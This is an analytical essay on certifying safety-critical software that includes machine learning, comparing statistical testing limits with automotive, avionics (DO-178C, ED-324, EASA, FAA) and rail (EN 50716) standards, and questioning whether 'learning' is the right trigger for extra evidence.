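Suppose dangerous failures happen independently, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of getting through t hours without one is e^(−rt). To claim with 99% confidence that the true rate is below r, the developer needs a failure-free test long enough that a system with rate r would pass it only 1% of the time. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 0.01 gives t = ln(100)/r, or about 4.6/r hours. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the same figures for the rates that industrial safety standards use.

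| Rate to demonstrate (per hour) | Hours without failure | Time on one unit | Time on 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 years | about half a year |
| 10⁻⁷ (the SIL 3 limit) | 46 million | 5,300 years | 53 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (the SIL 4 limit) | 460 million | 53,000 years | 525 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic failures of airliners) | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 5,300 years |

A developer could meet the requirement in the top row, but not the others for a new product. Even if all of the roughly 3,000 crossing detectors that IHI has supplied ran identical software day and night, they would need about seventeen and a half years without a single dangerous failure to demonstrate SIL 4. Retraining a network would arguably mean starting that period again, because the new weights make it a different program.

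This argument is older than deep learning and was made about ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a single unit would take 1.14 million years. Their figure is higher than the one in the table because they required a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter, and calculated the expected time to the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used a different argument to reach a similar conclusion. They showed that someone with no prior opinion about a program who sees it run for t hours without failing should give it only even odds of lasting another t hours.

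Simulation can speed up the testing. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but noted that doubts about the simulator and the method of judging which answers are correct then limit what the results can show. For the camera at the crossing, a developer would have to show that the network responds to a simulated child as it would to a real one.

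The calculation also assumes that future inputs will have the same distribution as those in the test. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions must be identical, not just similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches some software into a maintenance mode. The operating records show no failures because they don't include that combination, but the software will fail for a customer whose equipment occasionally produces it. A learned detector might fail on many such combinations, and its developers wouldn't have intended them or know what they were.

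For less demanding targets, testing can supply much more of the evidence. Pai considers a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. The system may miss no more than 2 signs in 10,000. The camera takes twelve pictures as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system can therefore meet its target even if the network misses the sign in about 12% of pictures. Pai estimates that checking the network's miss rate closely enough would take about 26,000 independent test images, which is practical.

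The weak point is the assumption that the misses are independent. A network that fails to detect a sign through fog in one picture will probably fail again in the next. If all twelve pictures succeeded or failed together, a network that missed one picture in ten would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

Ordinary software can't pass these tests either, and the standards don't require it to. Pai, however, expects aviation regulators to require both a rigorous process and a failure rate from learned components. The reason for the difference is that requirements, tracing and review make up for what testing can't show about hand-written code. Much of that evidence is missing for a trained network, and testing can't replace it at the highest levels. This is probably the strongest argument for naming the technique.

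### What a car standard asks of a neural network

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) measured how much of the conventional evidence is missing. ISO 26262 is the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. It grades risk from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D (highest). Its part on software lists 75 development techniques, with recommendations that depend on the grade.

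Salay and colleagues assumed that programmers would write the overall architecture and use machine learning only inside individual units, so they assessed the 34 techniques that apply to units. They put each one into one of three groups:

- Some techniques work unchanged, mostly because they ignore what is inside the unit. Testing at boundary values is one. Fault injection works too, since an engineer can break a network's connections on purpose.
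- Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues go through a design step by step.
- About 40%, or roughly 14 techniques, don't apply at all. A rule against using one variable name for two purposes means nothing for a network.

More than half of the techniques survive in some form, which is more than talk of broken foundations might suggest. But the highly recommended techniques that work unchanged are mainly those for the lower grades, so the losses are worse at the higher grades, where safety matters most. The count also gives every technique equal weight, though losing code review surely matters more than losing a rule about variable names.

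Their recommendations go well beyond the list of techniques. They wanted the standard to cover harm that occurs without any malfunction, as when a driver stops paying attention because the car seems to drive so well. They wanted developers to use fault-finding tools designed for machine learning, specify their training sets, and add safeguards such as redundant recognisers trained on different data. They advised against "end-to-end" designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. They also suggested that the standard state the intent of each technique, replacing the rule about variable names, for example, with "use accepted ways of making the design clearer".

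The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has responded mainly by adding documents alongside the standard. The second edition of ISO 26262, published in 2018, left the gap on data and training that Delseny and colleagues found. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles.

### Is learning the property that matters?

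Salay and colleagues observed that the techniques in ISO 26262 assume languages like C, in which a programmer writes instructions in order. This bias makes it hard to approve programs written in logic or functional languages, as well as those that use machine learning. The rule engine at the crossing would therefore face some of the same difficulties as the network, which complicates the case for singling out machine learning.

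The rules engine's difficulties go beyond paperwork. Each rule traces to a sentence that an expert wrote, but that doesn't show how the rules combine. Twenty rules that can each apply or not give about a million combinations, and an engine with 300 rules has more than anyone could test. Tests that use every rule once would cover all the rules but few of the combinations. Similarly, every line of a route-planning optimiser may trace to a textbook algorithm, yet nobody can predict the route it will choose.

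Complex ordinary code has these problems too. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that subtle design faults trouble all complex systems, and that a tiny change in input can completely change the output of any digital program. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In 2011 they added that there was still little hard evidence that the practices in the standards make software more reliable. The traditional evidence for safety may never have been as good as the case against neural networks implies.

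Some learned systems, however, cause little difficulty. Delseny and colleagues list linear and logistic regression among machine-learning methods and call them easily interpretable. A reviewer can read a loan scorer's weights and see how much each missed payment affects the score. Even a neural network can have a complete specification. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small one, built by Collins Aerospace, that replaces a slower conventional algorithm for suggesting cruising altitudes to pilots. If the old algorithm is correct, developers can use it to compute the right answer for any number of test inputs.

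These cases suggest that a rule should depend directly on whether a complete specification exists and whether a reviewer can follow how the system gets from input to output. Salay and colleagues come close to this by recommending that the standard set different requirements depending on whether engineers can fully specify the function. If they can, the standard could require conventional programming. If they can't, as with recognising pedestrians, it should allow machine learning and call for partial specifications, such as a rule that no pedestrian is over nine feet tall.

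Properties such as opacity are hard to use as a test because someone has to judge them. Opacity is a matter of degree, and a developer has every reason to argue that its own system is clear enough. A regulator can usually check from records whether the developer trained the system on data, and most of the systems in dispute today are neural networks, so the regulator might reasonably use training on data as a rougher test.

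Somebody wrote each of the rule engine's rules and can explain why it is there, and an engineer can correct one rule without changing the others. A network, by contrast, learns its behaviour from training data, and retraining it on slightly different data can completely change its internal structure, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. Requiring documentation of the data therefore makes sense for every learned system, including the loan scorer. Requiring extra safeguards because nobody can follow the system's reasoning makes sense for the camera network and the 300-rule engine, but is unnecessary for the loan scorer.

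## How has avionics assurance handled new software techniques?

Aviation engineers had a version of this argument before machine learning. When they rewrote their main software standard in the 2000s, the old text didn't fit three techniques: building software from graphical models, object-oriented programming, and mathematical proof. They kept one list of objectives for everyone and added a supplement for each technique that changes how developers can meet those objectives. Standards committees are now attempting something similar for machine learning and finding it harder.

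### Severity first, then a list of objectives

The law contains little about software. Vidot and colleagues summarise the European certification rules as requiring aircraft systems to safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. The detail is in industry standards, which regulators accept as one way of complying. The standard for software on board an aircraft is DO-178C, which RTCA, an American industry body, published in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the same text as ED-12C.

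Before anyone writes software, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped, or went wrong without anyone noticing. They then classify the worst outcome and use that classification to assign the Development Assurance Level (DAL).

Suppose one system suggests the next radio frequency to the pilot. If the suggestion is wrong, the pilot hears no reply and looks up the right frequency, which might count as a minor failure. Another system steers the aircraft down to the runway in fog. If its guidance is wrong and nobody notices, the aircraft could hit the ground, which is catastrophic. The level then determines how many of DO-178C's objectives the developer must meet, and how many of those need someone other than the author to do the checking:

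| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | 0 |

The counts are only a rough guide to effort. Level A has just two more objectives than Level B, but one of them is MC/DC, the strict form of structural coverage, and Level A also requires independent checks on twelve more objectives. The count rises most from Level D to Level C. At Level D, developers mainly have to show that the software meets its high-level requirements. From Level C upwards, they must also write detailed requirements, trace the code to them, and measure which statements their tests executed.

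DO-178C is therefore close to technique-neutral at Level D and much less so above it. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2021), Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel used this to argue that a learned system could meet every objective of the existing standards at low criticality, given some assumptions about how engineers develop it. Most of the difficulty with neural networks arises at levels where developers must account for the software's internals.

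### The supplements of 2011

Each supplement adds, changes or removes objectives for projects that use its technique. The DAL still depends on the hazard assessment, so using a model or an object-oriented language doesn't make a project more or less critical.

DO-331 covers model-based development, in which engineers draw a system as connected blocks and often generate the code from the drawing. Under the main standard, people check a design largely by reading it. DO-331 lets developers run the model in a simulator and count the results towards several of those checks, such as whether the design complies with the requirements above it. Developers who do this must show that the simulation cases, procedures and results are correct. They must also keep requirements outside the model, because otherwise they would be checking the model against itself.

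DO-332 covers object-oriented programming, which is hard to assure mainly because of dynamic binding. With dynamic binding, one line of code can run different routines depending on the object it is handling. A line that reads a sensor might run the pressure sensor's routine on one pass and the temperature sensor's on the next, so a reviewer can't tell from the line alone which routine will run. DO-332 adds an objective called local type consistency, which requires any object the line handles to be a safe substitute for the general type named in the code. Developers can prove this formally, run the general type's tests on every specific type that can replace it, or test every routine that each call could run.

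DO-333 covers formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a program has some property. Because a proof can cover every input and a test covers only one, developers can use proofs in place of some tests. It then makes little sense to measure which lines of code the tests ran, so developers instead have to show that the requirements they proved are complete and that the program contains no code or data flow that those requirements don't explain. They still run some tests on the aircraft's actual computer, because a proof about code doesn't cover the hardware.

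Developers took up the three techniques very unevenly. Vidot and colleagues, two of whom worked at Airbus, list model-based engineering as one of the two usual ways of developing aircraft software. But they wrote in 2021, ten years after DO-332, that dynamic binding and polymorphism (the closely related practice of using one interface for many types) had never been used in safety-critical systems, because the benefit didn't justify the extra cost of development and validation. The use of formal methods falls somewhere in between. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues describe in *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013) how Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs, but Airbus is one of the few companies with the staff and tools to do so.

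Airbus was using both models and proofs on the A380, which entered service in 2007, four years before the supplements came out. For both techniques, the committee wrote down what engineers already did and regulators had already accepted. With dynamic binding, the committee wrote the rules first, and few engineers wanted to use them. A supplement evidently can't create demand for a technique, though it can make an existing practice easier to repeat.

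### Three properties for any technique

In the second half of the 2010s, the FAA and NASA tried to develop criteria that would never need a supplement for a new technique. The result was the Overarching Properties, which Michael Holloway of NASA explained in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019). The properties are intent, correctness and innocuity, and a product that has all three should be suitable for installation on an aircraft.

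A warning that sounds when an aircraft is low with its wheels up can illustrate intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means what the engineers wrote down is right and complete for what people need. "Sound below 500 feet with the wheels up" would fail on intent, because every airliner is below 500 feet with its wheels up shortly after take-off. Correctness means the finished product does what the engineers wrote down, under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. The product could include a maintenance mode that silences the warning on the ground, but that mode must not be able to silence it in the air.

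These definitions were attractive because they don't depend on code, models or data. But the properties haven't replaced DO-178C and have been used mainly in research, including a 2023 report for the FAA in which Paul and colleagues at GE applied them to machine learning.

The likely reason is that the three properties are harder to assess. Each applicant writes its own argument, and the inspector has to decide whether it is convincing with much less to compare it to, so two inspectors might well disagree. With the 71 objectives, an applicant and an inspector can go down the list and agree on what is missing, so a company with a fleet to certify would probably choose the list.

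The properties also don't remove the difficulty with neural networks. To show innocuity, an engineer has to identify the parts of the product that its intended behaviour doesn't need. In a network with a million weights, nobody can identify the surplus ones. The same criterion applies to every technique, but the engineer still needs evidence specific to neural networks to meet it.

### A standard for learned components

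In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, set up a joint committee to write a standard for that evidence. The standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee presented the seventh draft to an FAA meeting in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

The draft is a separate standard, not a fourth supplement to DO-178C. Its basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For a runway detector, this would include the network and the code that crops and rescales each camera image. It makes sense to assess them together because the detector may fail if the aircraft scales images differently from how they were scaled in training, even though a reviewer who looked at the scaling code alone would find no bug in it. Engineers working on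 the rest of the aircraft can assign requirements and an assurance level to the constituent, as they would to any other part.

The first issue of the standard covers only models that are trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) and stay fixed after training. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground-based air traffic systems. Developers must still do the functional hazard assessment. They can't use the standard for a constituent that needs a level above DAL C, or the equivalent for air traffic systems.

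SAE International and EUROCAE present the cap as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. It also matches what testing can practically demonstrate fairly well. For large airliners, engineers aim to keep failures with major effects, the Level C category, below about one per 100,000 flight hours. By the earlier calculation, a developer testing 100 units could demonstrate that rate in about half a year. The target for hazardous failures is a hundred times stricter, and demonstrating it would take about half a century. Below the cap, test results can make up for much of what reviewers can't learn by reading a network.

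The cap applies to the component rather than the whole function. SAE's guidelines for developing aircraft systems allow a Level C component in a function whose failure could be catastrophic, if an independent Level A component protects against the same failure and an error in the Level C component alone could cause no more than major harm. A learned runway detector could therefore help with a landing if another component prevents it from causing a crash.

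The technique used determines which projects fall under the draft and what evidence they must provide. Hazard determines how strict the objectives are, up to a ceiling that exists only because of the technique. None of the 2011 supplements had such a ceiling.

The committee also had to decide what makes a model correct. It holds that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted amount of error. A detector can therefore miss some runways and still be correct, if it misses few enough. This departs from DO-178C, under which a wrong answer for a known input would be a bug that the developer had to fix or justify leaving in.

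The standard is running late. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. June 2027 is the target for worked examples and for an analysis of what reinforcement learning would need. A second issue of the standard is to cover more techniques.

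### Grading by how much authority the machine has

The committee's standard would give developers a way to comply with rules that, in Europe, EASA is writing. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. The AI Act obliges EASA to carry the Act's requirements for high-risk systems over into aviation law, and EASA drafted the proposal in response, so it had little choice about naming AI.

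According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments on EASA's proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses by September. The proposal contains general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation.

EASA's proposal would cover unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, but the first issue of the industry standard, ED-324, would not. A company with such a system could fall under the rules without having an agreed industry method for satisfying them.

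EASA also grades AI by how much a person hands over to it. The levels below follow the agency's own summary and the finer divisions in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A, 1B | Sharpens what the person perceives (1A) or helps choose an action (1B) | Makes every decision |
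| 2A, 2B | Selects and carries out actions, towards the person's goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | Keeps control and can override it |
| 3A, 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Steps in when alerted (3A) or takes no part (3B) |

The November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. The systems developers showed at EASA's September conference included FOR-DEC AI, which helps a crew organise information and compare options, while the pilot makes the decision. It would presumably be Level 1B.

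This scale measures the AI's authority, while the DAL reflects how serious its failure would be. An AI that controlled the cabin reading lights without human involvement would be at Level 3B, though its failure would have no effect on safety. An AI that helped a pilot see the runway in fog might be at Level 1A and still have a high DAL, because the pilot would be relying on it close to the ground. EASA uses both scales to decide how much evidence a developer must provide. The level of authority matters most for evidence about people, such as whether a pilot could notice a mistake and take over in time. EASA also warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough by itself.

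Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when equipment fails. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes draft guidance from June 2026 that would also count a system's benefits. Under it, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a set floor, and an EASA board would decide each case.

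There is a reasonable case for this, since a warning system that prevents ten accidents and causes one is better than no system. But the case doesn't depend on AI, because a developer whose hand-written software gave the same warnings could fairly ask for the same reduction. The reduction also means that the software gets less scrutiny because of a benefit the developer has to estimate before the system has been in service for long. EASA partly addresses this by allowing "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal flying to collect data.

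### Is a rule engine different from ordinary code?

EASA's June 2026 guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, extends the agency's work to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. It was open for comment until 12 August. The agency counts a reasoning engine as AI because the engine draws its own inferences, but does not count the traceable, hand-written rules that aircraft software has contained for decades.

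EASA's test can classify one program as AI and another as not AI even when both always give the same output. Suppose an engine monitor receives ten yes-or-no facts, such as "oil pressure is low" and "vibration is high", and uses thirty rules to decide whether to advise a shutdown. One developer writes the rules as a chain of if-statements. Another puts the same rules in a file and installs a reasoning engine to apply them. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, so a tester can run every one through both programs and confirm that they always agree. Under EASA's test, only the second program is AI.

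A third developer might run the reasoning engine in the office, record its answer to each of the 1,024 combinations, and install only the resulting table on the aircraft. DO-178C's objectives already require developers to show that data files of this kind are correct and complete, so a regulator seems to have little reason to want extra evidence for the table.

Traceability doesn't clearly separate reasoning engines from ordinary code either. A reasoning engine can usually list the rules it applied to reach an answer. Route-planning programs are ordinary code, but most can't explain their answers as well. It is harder to show that a large set of rules has no gaps or contradictions. Under EASA's proposal, developers would have to address this by showing that the knowledge base is correct and complete.

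The required evidence is therefore sensible, but the criterion for requiring it is slightly off. The criterion should be whether the developer can check all the combinations, by testing or by proof. That is easy with ten facts, but forty facts give about a trillion combinations, and the developer would then need some other argument, even if a programmer had written all the rules as if-statements. The presence of a reasoning engine is easier to check, so, like training on data, it can serve as a rough test, as long as the amount of evidence required then depends on the size of the problem.

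The choice of trigger will also affect what companies build. In the previous issue of the Concept Paper (March 2024), EASA observed that high safety standards were already pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI. If symbolic AI now brings extra work and if-statements don't, some developers will presumably turn their rule files back into code. That may be an improvement for thirty rules, but with three thousand the program would be harder to review than the rule file was.

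### The FAA treats AI as one more kind of automation

The FAA's main document on the subject is its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Its first principle is to use existing requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate. The agency expects its regulations for aircraft systems to be adequate for learned AI because they already require equipment to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazard. It would also keep the existing method of assigning a DAL. But it accepts that the guidance for software and complex hardware is "not adequate" for learned components, since nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements.

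Regulators in Europe and the US agree that the severity of a failure should set the level of assurance, and that learned components need different evidence. They disagree about how to handle problems between pilots and automation. The FAA holds that these are human-factors problems, and that regulators should treat them as AI problems only where AI brings a risk that other automation doesn't. An ordinary autopilot selects and carries out actions while the pilot watches and can override it. That much authority would put it at Level 2 on EASA's scale, but it gets no level because it isn't AI.

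The FAA's position is more consistent than EASA's. A pilot who has stopped paying attention is in the same danger whether a neural network or a hand-written program is flying. EASA could reply that pilots can learn an autopilot's modes from a manual, while a learned system may fail in conditions that no manual lists. Where that is true, the system falls under the FAA's own exception.

The agencies also use different language. EASA describes its Level 2B as "human-AI teaming". The FAA, which holds the designer responsible, objects to such terms because they blur who is responsible when something goes wrong. It writes that AI "cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions".

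EASA separates symbolic AI from ordinary code, while the FAA separates what engineers designed from what a system learned. A rule engine is designed, so an American developer could probably certify one under DO-178C as it stands. Among learned systems, the FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Engineers can assess a fixed model and each of its updates before flight, but they can't do that for a model that changes during flight.

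The FAA doubts that a single guideline on evidence would suit every application, so it records its agreements with applicants in issue papers for each project. It also wants companies to start with lower-stakes applications. A system whose failure could lead to loss of control might need only Level D on a small drone, but would normally need Level A on an airliner.

The FAA is now introducing an AI system of its own, SMART, across the country. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported in November that House Democrats had asked for details of the system's safety testing, staff training and oversight. The roadmap covers aircraft and related systems, so it doesn't settle what evidence the FAA should provide for a system it uses itself.

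### Can a supplement for each technique keep pace?

Avionics assurance has been slow to cover new software techniques. The committee that wrote DO-178C started in 2005 and took more than six years, and the FAA formally recognised the result in 2013. By then, object-oriented programming had been common outside aviation for about twenty years. The machine-learning committee started in 2019 and will have taken at least seven years to cover one family of techniques, up to Level C. In that time, large language models went from a research topic to everyday products. EASA has already included them in its draft guidance, but no avionics standard covers them.

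The delay does less harm than one might expect from those dates. The FAA found that aircraft makers mainly want to use AI for complex algorithms and image processing, and the first issue of ED-324 suits much of that work. Applicants can also seek approval for a technique that has no standard, because DO-178C is one accepted way of complying with the law and they can propose another. Airbus did so with proofs on the A380, and applicants can do so now through the FAA's issue papers or EASA's equivalent, the Certification Review Item.

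Project-by-project agreement has drawbacks. Each company has to negotiate for itself, which a large manufacturer can afford more easily than a start-up, and other companies may never learn what the regulator accepted. The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market.

A more serious problem is the lack of experience with learned components above Level C. Committees write good supplements when they have experience to draw on, as they did after years of work with models and proofs. They have very little for these components, and the cap will make them slow to gain more. The FAA's approach is to learn from drones and other low-risk uses first. That should teach engineers and inspectors which methods find faults, but it won't provide much direct evidence about an airliner's runway detector, because a network's test results apply only to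 that network in the conditions where it ran.

These techniques have changed only the evidence required, not the hazard assessment or the levels, so a committee could save time by keeping the common parts in one document and writing a short annex for each technique. EASA is moving in this direction. Its W-shaped development process has two stages. The first covers whatever shapes the system's behaviour, such as training data for a network, simulated scenarios for reinforcement learning, or a knowledge base for a rule engine. In the second, engineers implement and verify the result much as they would any other software. A new technique would mostly affect the first stage. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) describes the machine-learning version, learning assurance, as EASA's equivalent of development assurance for traditional software.

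An annex of that sort would work for any technique that yields a finished product, but not for a system that keeps learning in service, because the evidence would apply to a version that no longer exists. The FAA regards such systems as a research topic and thinks they may need new regulations, with active monitoring or recurrent certification of each aircraft's system after it enters service.

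## How has rail assurance handled new software techniques?

Rail committees graded software techniques themselves, whereas avionics committees gave developers a list of objectives and wrote supplements for new techniques. Europe's software standard for signalling and trains is EN 50716, which the standards body CENELEC approved in October 2023 to replace the older EN 50128. Its tables list "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" as "not recommended" at every safety integrity level. This requirement is clearly based on technique, though the entry began as a warning about something much narrower.

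### What "not recommended" obliges a developer to do

The tables apply once engineers have analysed the hazards and assigned an integrity level to each function. In Annex A of the standard, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), each technique has a grade for every level, from Basic Integrity (below SIL 1) up to SIL 4:

| Grade | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory (M) | Use the technique |
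| Highly recommended (HR) | Use it, or record the reasons for using something else |
| Recommended (R) | Consider it as part of a package of techniques |
| No recommendation (–) | Nothing either way |
| Not recommended (NR) | Avoid it, or record the reasons for using it |

A developer may use a "not recommended" technique but has to explain why in the software quality assurance plan, which takes about as much paperwork as leaving out a highly recommended one.

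The bigger problem is uncertainty about whether the assessor will accept a new technique. If a developer chooses one of the approved combinations of techniques in Annex A, an independent assessor must accept the choice and check only that the developer applied it correctly. With any other combination, the assessor "may find this acceptable". A company that puts a neural network into a SIL 4 function could spend years on the product and then fail to persuade the assessor.

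The rail standard is more open than the avionics draft, ED-324, in that a developer can propose a learned component even at SIL 4, whereas ED-324 rules them out above Level C. But ED-324 sets out the evidence a developer needs at Level C and below, while the rail table has no criteria for what counts as a good reason to use machine learning.

### The reasons CENELEC gives

The AI entry is in Table A.3, which covers software architecture. Most of the table's 19 entries are ways to prevent, detect or survive faults while the software runs, and two are often proposed as protection against a learned component's mistakes.

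The first is the safety bag, a monitor that runs on a separate computer and follows a different specification. It is meant to ensure that the main computer's actions are safe, whether or not they are correct (IEC, 2000). At the level crossing, a safety bag might hold the signal at red whenever the barriers are up, regardless of the detector's output. CENELEC recommends safety bags from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

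The other is diverse programming, in which developers implement one specification in several different ways and the system compares the results. If the versions disagree, the system can stop the train. CENELEC recommends this at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4. IEC points out that because the versions share a specification, comparing them won't reveal that every developer misread it. There would be no grade for the combination of a learned detector and a hand-written safety controller, only for each part.

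CENELEC explains its caution about machine learning in Annex C.3, which is non-binding guidance. The annex describes four challenges that nobody can yet be confident of solving. Three are familiar: the training data may omit situations that arise in practice, engineers can't tell how much of the trained software their tests cover, and small changes to an image can completely change the answer. The fourth is that engineers can't make up for the poor test coverage with static analysis (checking code without running it), because they can't analyse the trained software's structure.

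The remaining challenge is to check that the system has learned the right function. This is hard because machine learning is useful mainly because it generalises to cases nobody defined beforehand. Engineers would hardly need a network to detect children on a crossing if they could list every picture of one, but without that list they cannot check the network completely.

C.3 also requires the overall software to achieve an integrity level that matches its function. If a learned application has to meet a SIL, its developers must write the model's program and the training algorithm according to the ordinary rules and add further measures for the training process and the trained result. In the terms used for the crossing, the hazard sets the stringency and the technique changes the evidence. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with Table A.3, which gives the same grade at SIL 1 as at SIL 4.

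The rule-engine detector fits even less well. The entry's title covers it, since most definitions of AI include rule engines, but all four challenges are about machine learning. C.3 doesn't mention gaps and contradictions among rules, which are the rule engine's real problems.

### From fault correction to all of AI

The entry goes back to IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC (1997), a late draft of the software part, lists "Artificial intelligence - fault correction" in its architecture table. It makes no recommendation on the technique at SIL 1 and grades it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. The 2011 edition of the rail standard EN 50128 had an entry of the same name and graded it "not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards.

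This meant a particular use of AI. IEC describes an AI system that watches for trends in the main system, forecasts faults and corrects them. The AI was the expert system of the 1980s, and the references are a 1986 conference paper and a 1989 textbook on expert systems. Its rules "might be derived directly from the specifications", which is close to the opposite of machine learning. The description is quite favourable, suggesting that AI could support such work "in a very efficient way". Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, quotes the same words from the 2010 edition.

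The committee's concern seems to have been the correction of faults. A note under the description refers readers to a warning about error-correcting codes, which says that safety-related systems should normally discard faulty data because only some errors can be corrected properly. If the crossing radar returned a garbled reading, for example, a fault-correcting program would estimate the correct reading and carry on, whereas a cautious designer would have the system discard the reading and leave the signal at red.

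The grades of some other entries support this interpretation:

| Technique | IEC draft, 1997 (SIL 1, 2, 3, 4) | CENELEC, 2023 (SIL 1–2, SIL 3–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety bag | –, R, R, R | R, R |
| Diverse programming | R, R, R, HR | R, HR |
| Backward recovery (return to an earlier state) | R, R, R, R | NR, NR |
| Forward recovery (repair the current state) | R, R, R, R | NR, NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration (move work to parts that still function) | –, NR, NR, NR | NR, NR |
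| AI | –, NR, NR, NR (fault correction only) | NR, NR (all AI and machine learning) |

Backward recovery, forward recovery and dynamic reconfiguration keep a faulty system running by changing its state or structure, as AI fault correction would. A train can usually stop safely, so rail engineers have less reason to accept the risk of changing a faulty system while it runs.

In 2023 CENELEC changed the entry's name to "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" and kept the grades. Section D.1 of the standard's list of techniques, which held the old description, now reads "Intentionally left blank", and the table refers readers to C.3 instead. The change extended a warning about one possible use of AI in a running system, correcting faults, to AI in general, including a neural network that only processes camera images.

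CENELEC gave new reasons along with the new name. They are good reasons for neural networks but much weaker for symbolic AI, which rail had already used successfully. IEC's description of the safety bag cites the paper "Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety", which came out of work on Elektra, an interlocking (the equipment that prevents signals and points from setting conflicting routes) that entered service in Austria in 1989. One of Elektra's two channels is a conventional program, and the other is a rule-based expert system that checks the first channel's commands against safety rules. In today's Table A.3, the expert system would be "recommended" as a safety bag and "not recommended" as AI.

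### What the 2026 draft would change

In April 2026 CENELEC sent its members prA1, a draft amendment to EN 50716. According to CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), the draft contains no new technical requirements. It would expand the guidance in C.3, including on generative AI, and add clarifications to Annex A and to the clauses on architecture and support tools.

EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Estonian standards body, reports that the working group planned to clear up misunderstandings by reminding readers that Table A.3 is meant mainly for the architecture of safety-related functions and doesn't strictly apply to support tools. Some readers had presumably taken "not recommended" to mean that AI shouldn't be used for anything on a rail project. Under the clarified text, an engineer could ask a language model to suggest test cases without putting AI into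 the signalling system. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* lists other possible uses, such as tracing requirements, drafting documents and checking code for errors. The standard's separate rules on tool classes would still apply to these tools.

The working group also wanted to give examples of AI in software that isn't safety-critical. The entry for Basic Integrity is a dash, so the standard has never discouraged using a learned system there for tasks such as estimating how full each carriage is.

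The draft does not change the grades for safety functions. EVS explains that the standards for verifying AI in fields such as rail are still immature, which makes it hard to relax the provisions yet. That is reasonable, but it could become circular, because the committee is waiting for accepted methods while the grade discourages the projects in which engineers would develop them.

The committee could have made the entry more specific without approving machine learning in general. IEC's table of programming languages does this for C, a language in which programmers easily make dangerous mistakes. The table rates unrestricted C "not recommended" at SIL 3 and 4, but rates C with a restricted subset, a coding standard and static analysis tools "highly recommended" at every level. A similar entry for AI might keep the low grade for a neural network that acts alone and give a better one to a fixed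 network with documented data and an independent monitor. Someone would first have to show that those safeguards work as well for networks as the subset does for C.

CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to comment on prA1, which the Estonian catalogue still lists as a draft. If the members approve it, CENELEC proposes to give countries twelve months to adopt it. Countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw national standards that conflict with EN 50716, including versions of EN 50128, which has the older and narrower wording.

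### The technique that rail came to trust

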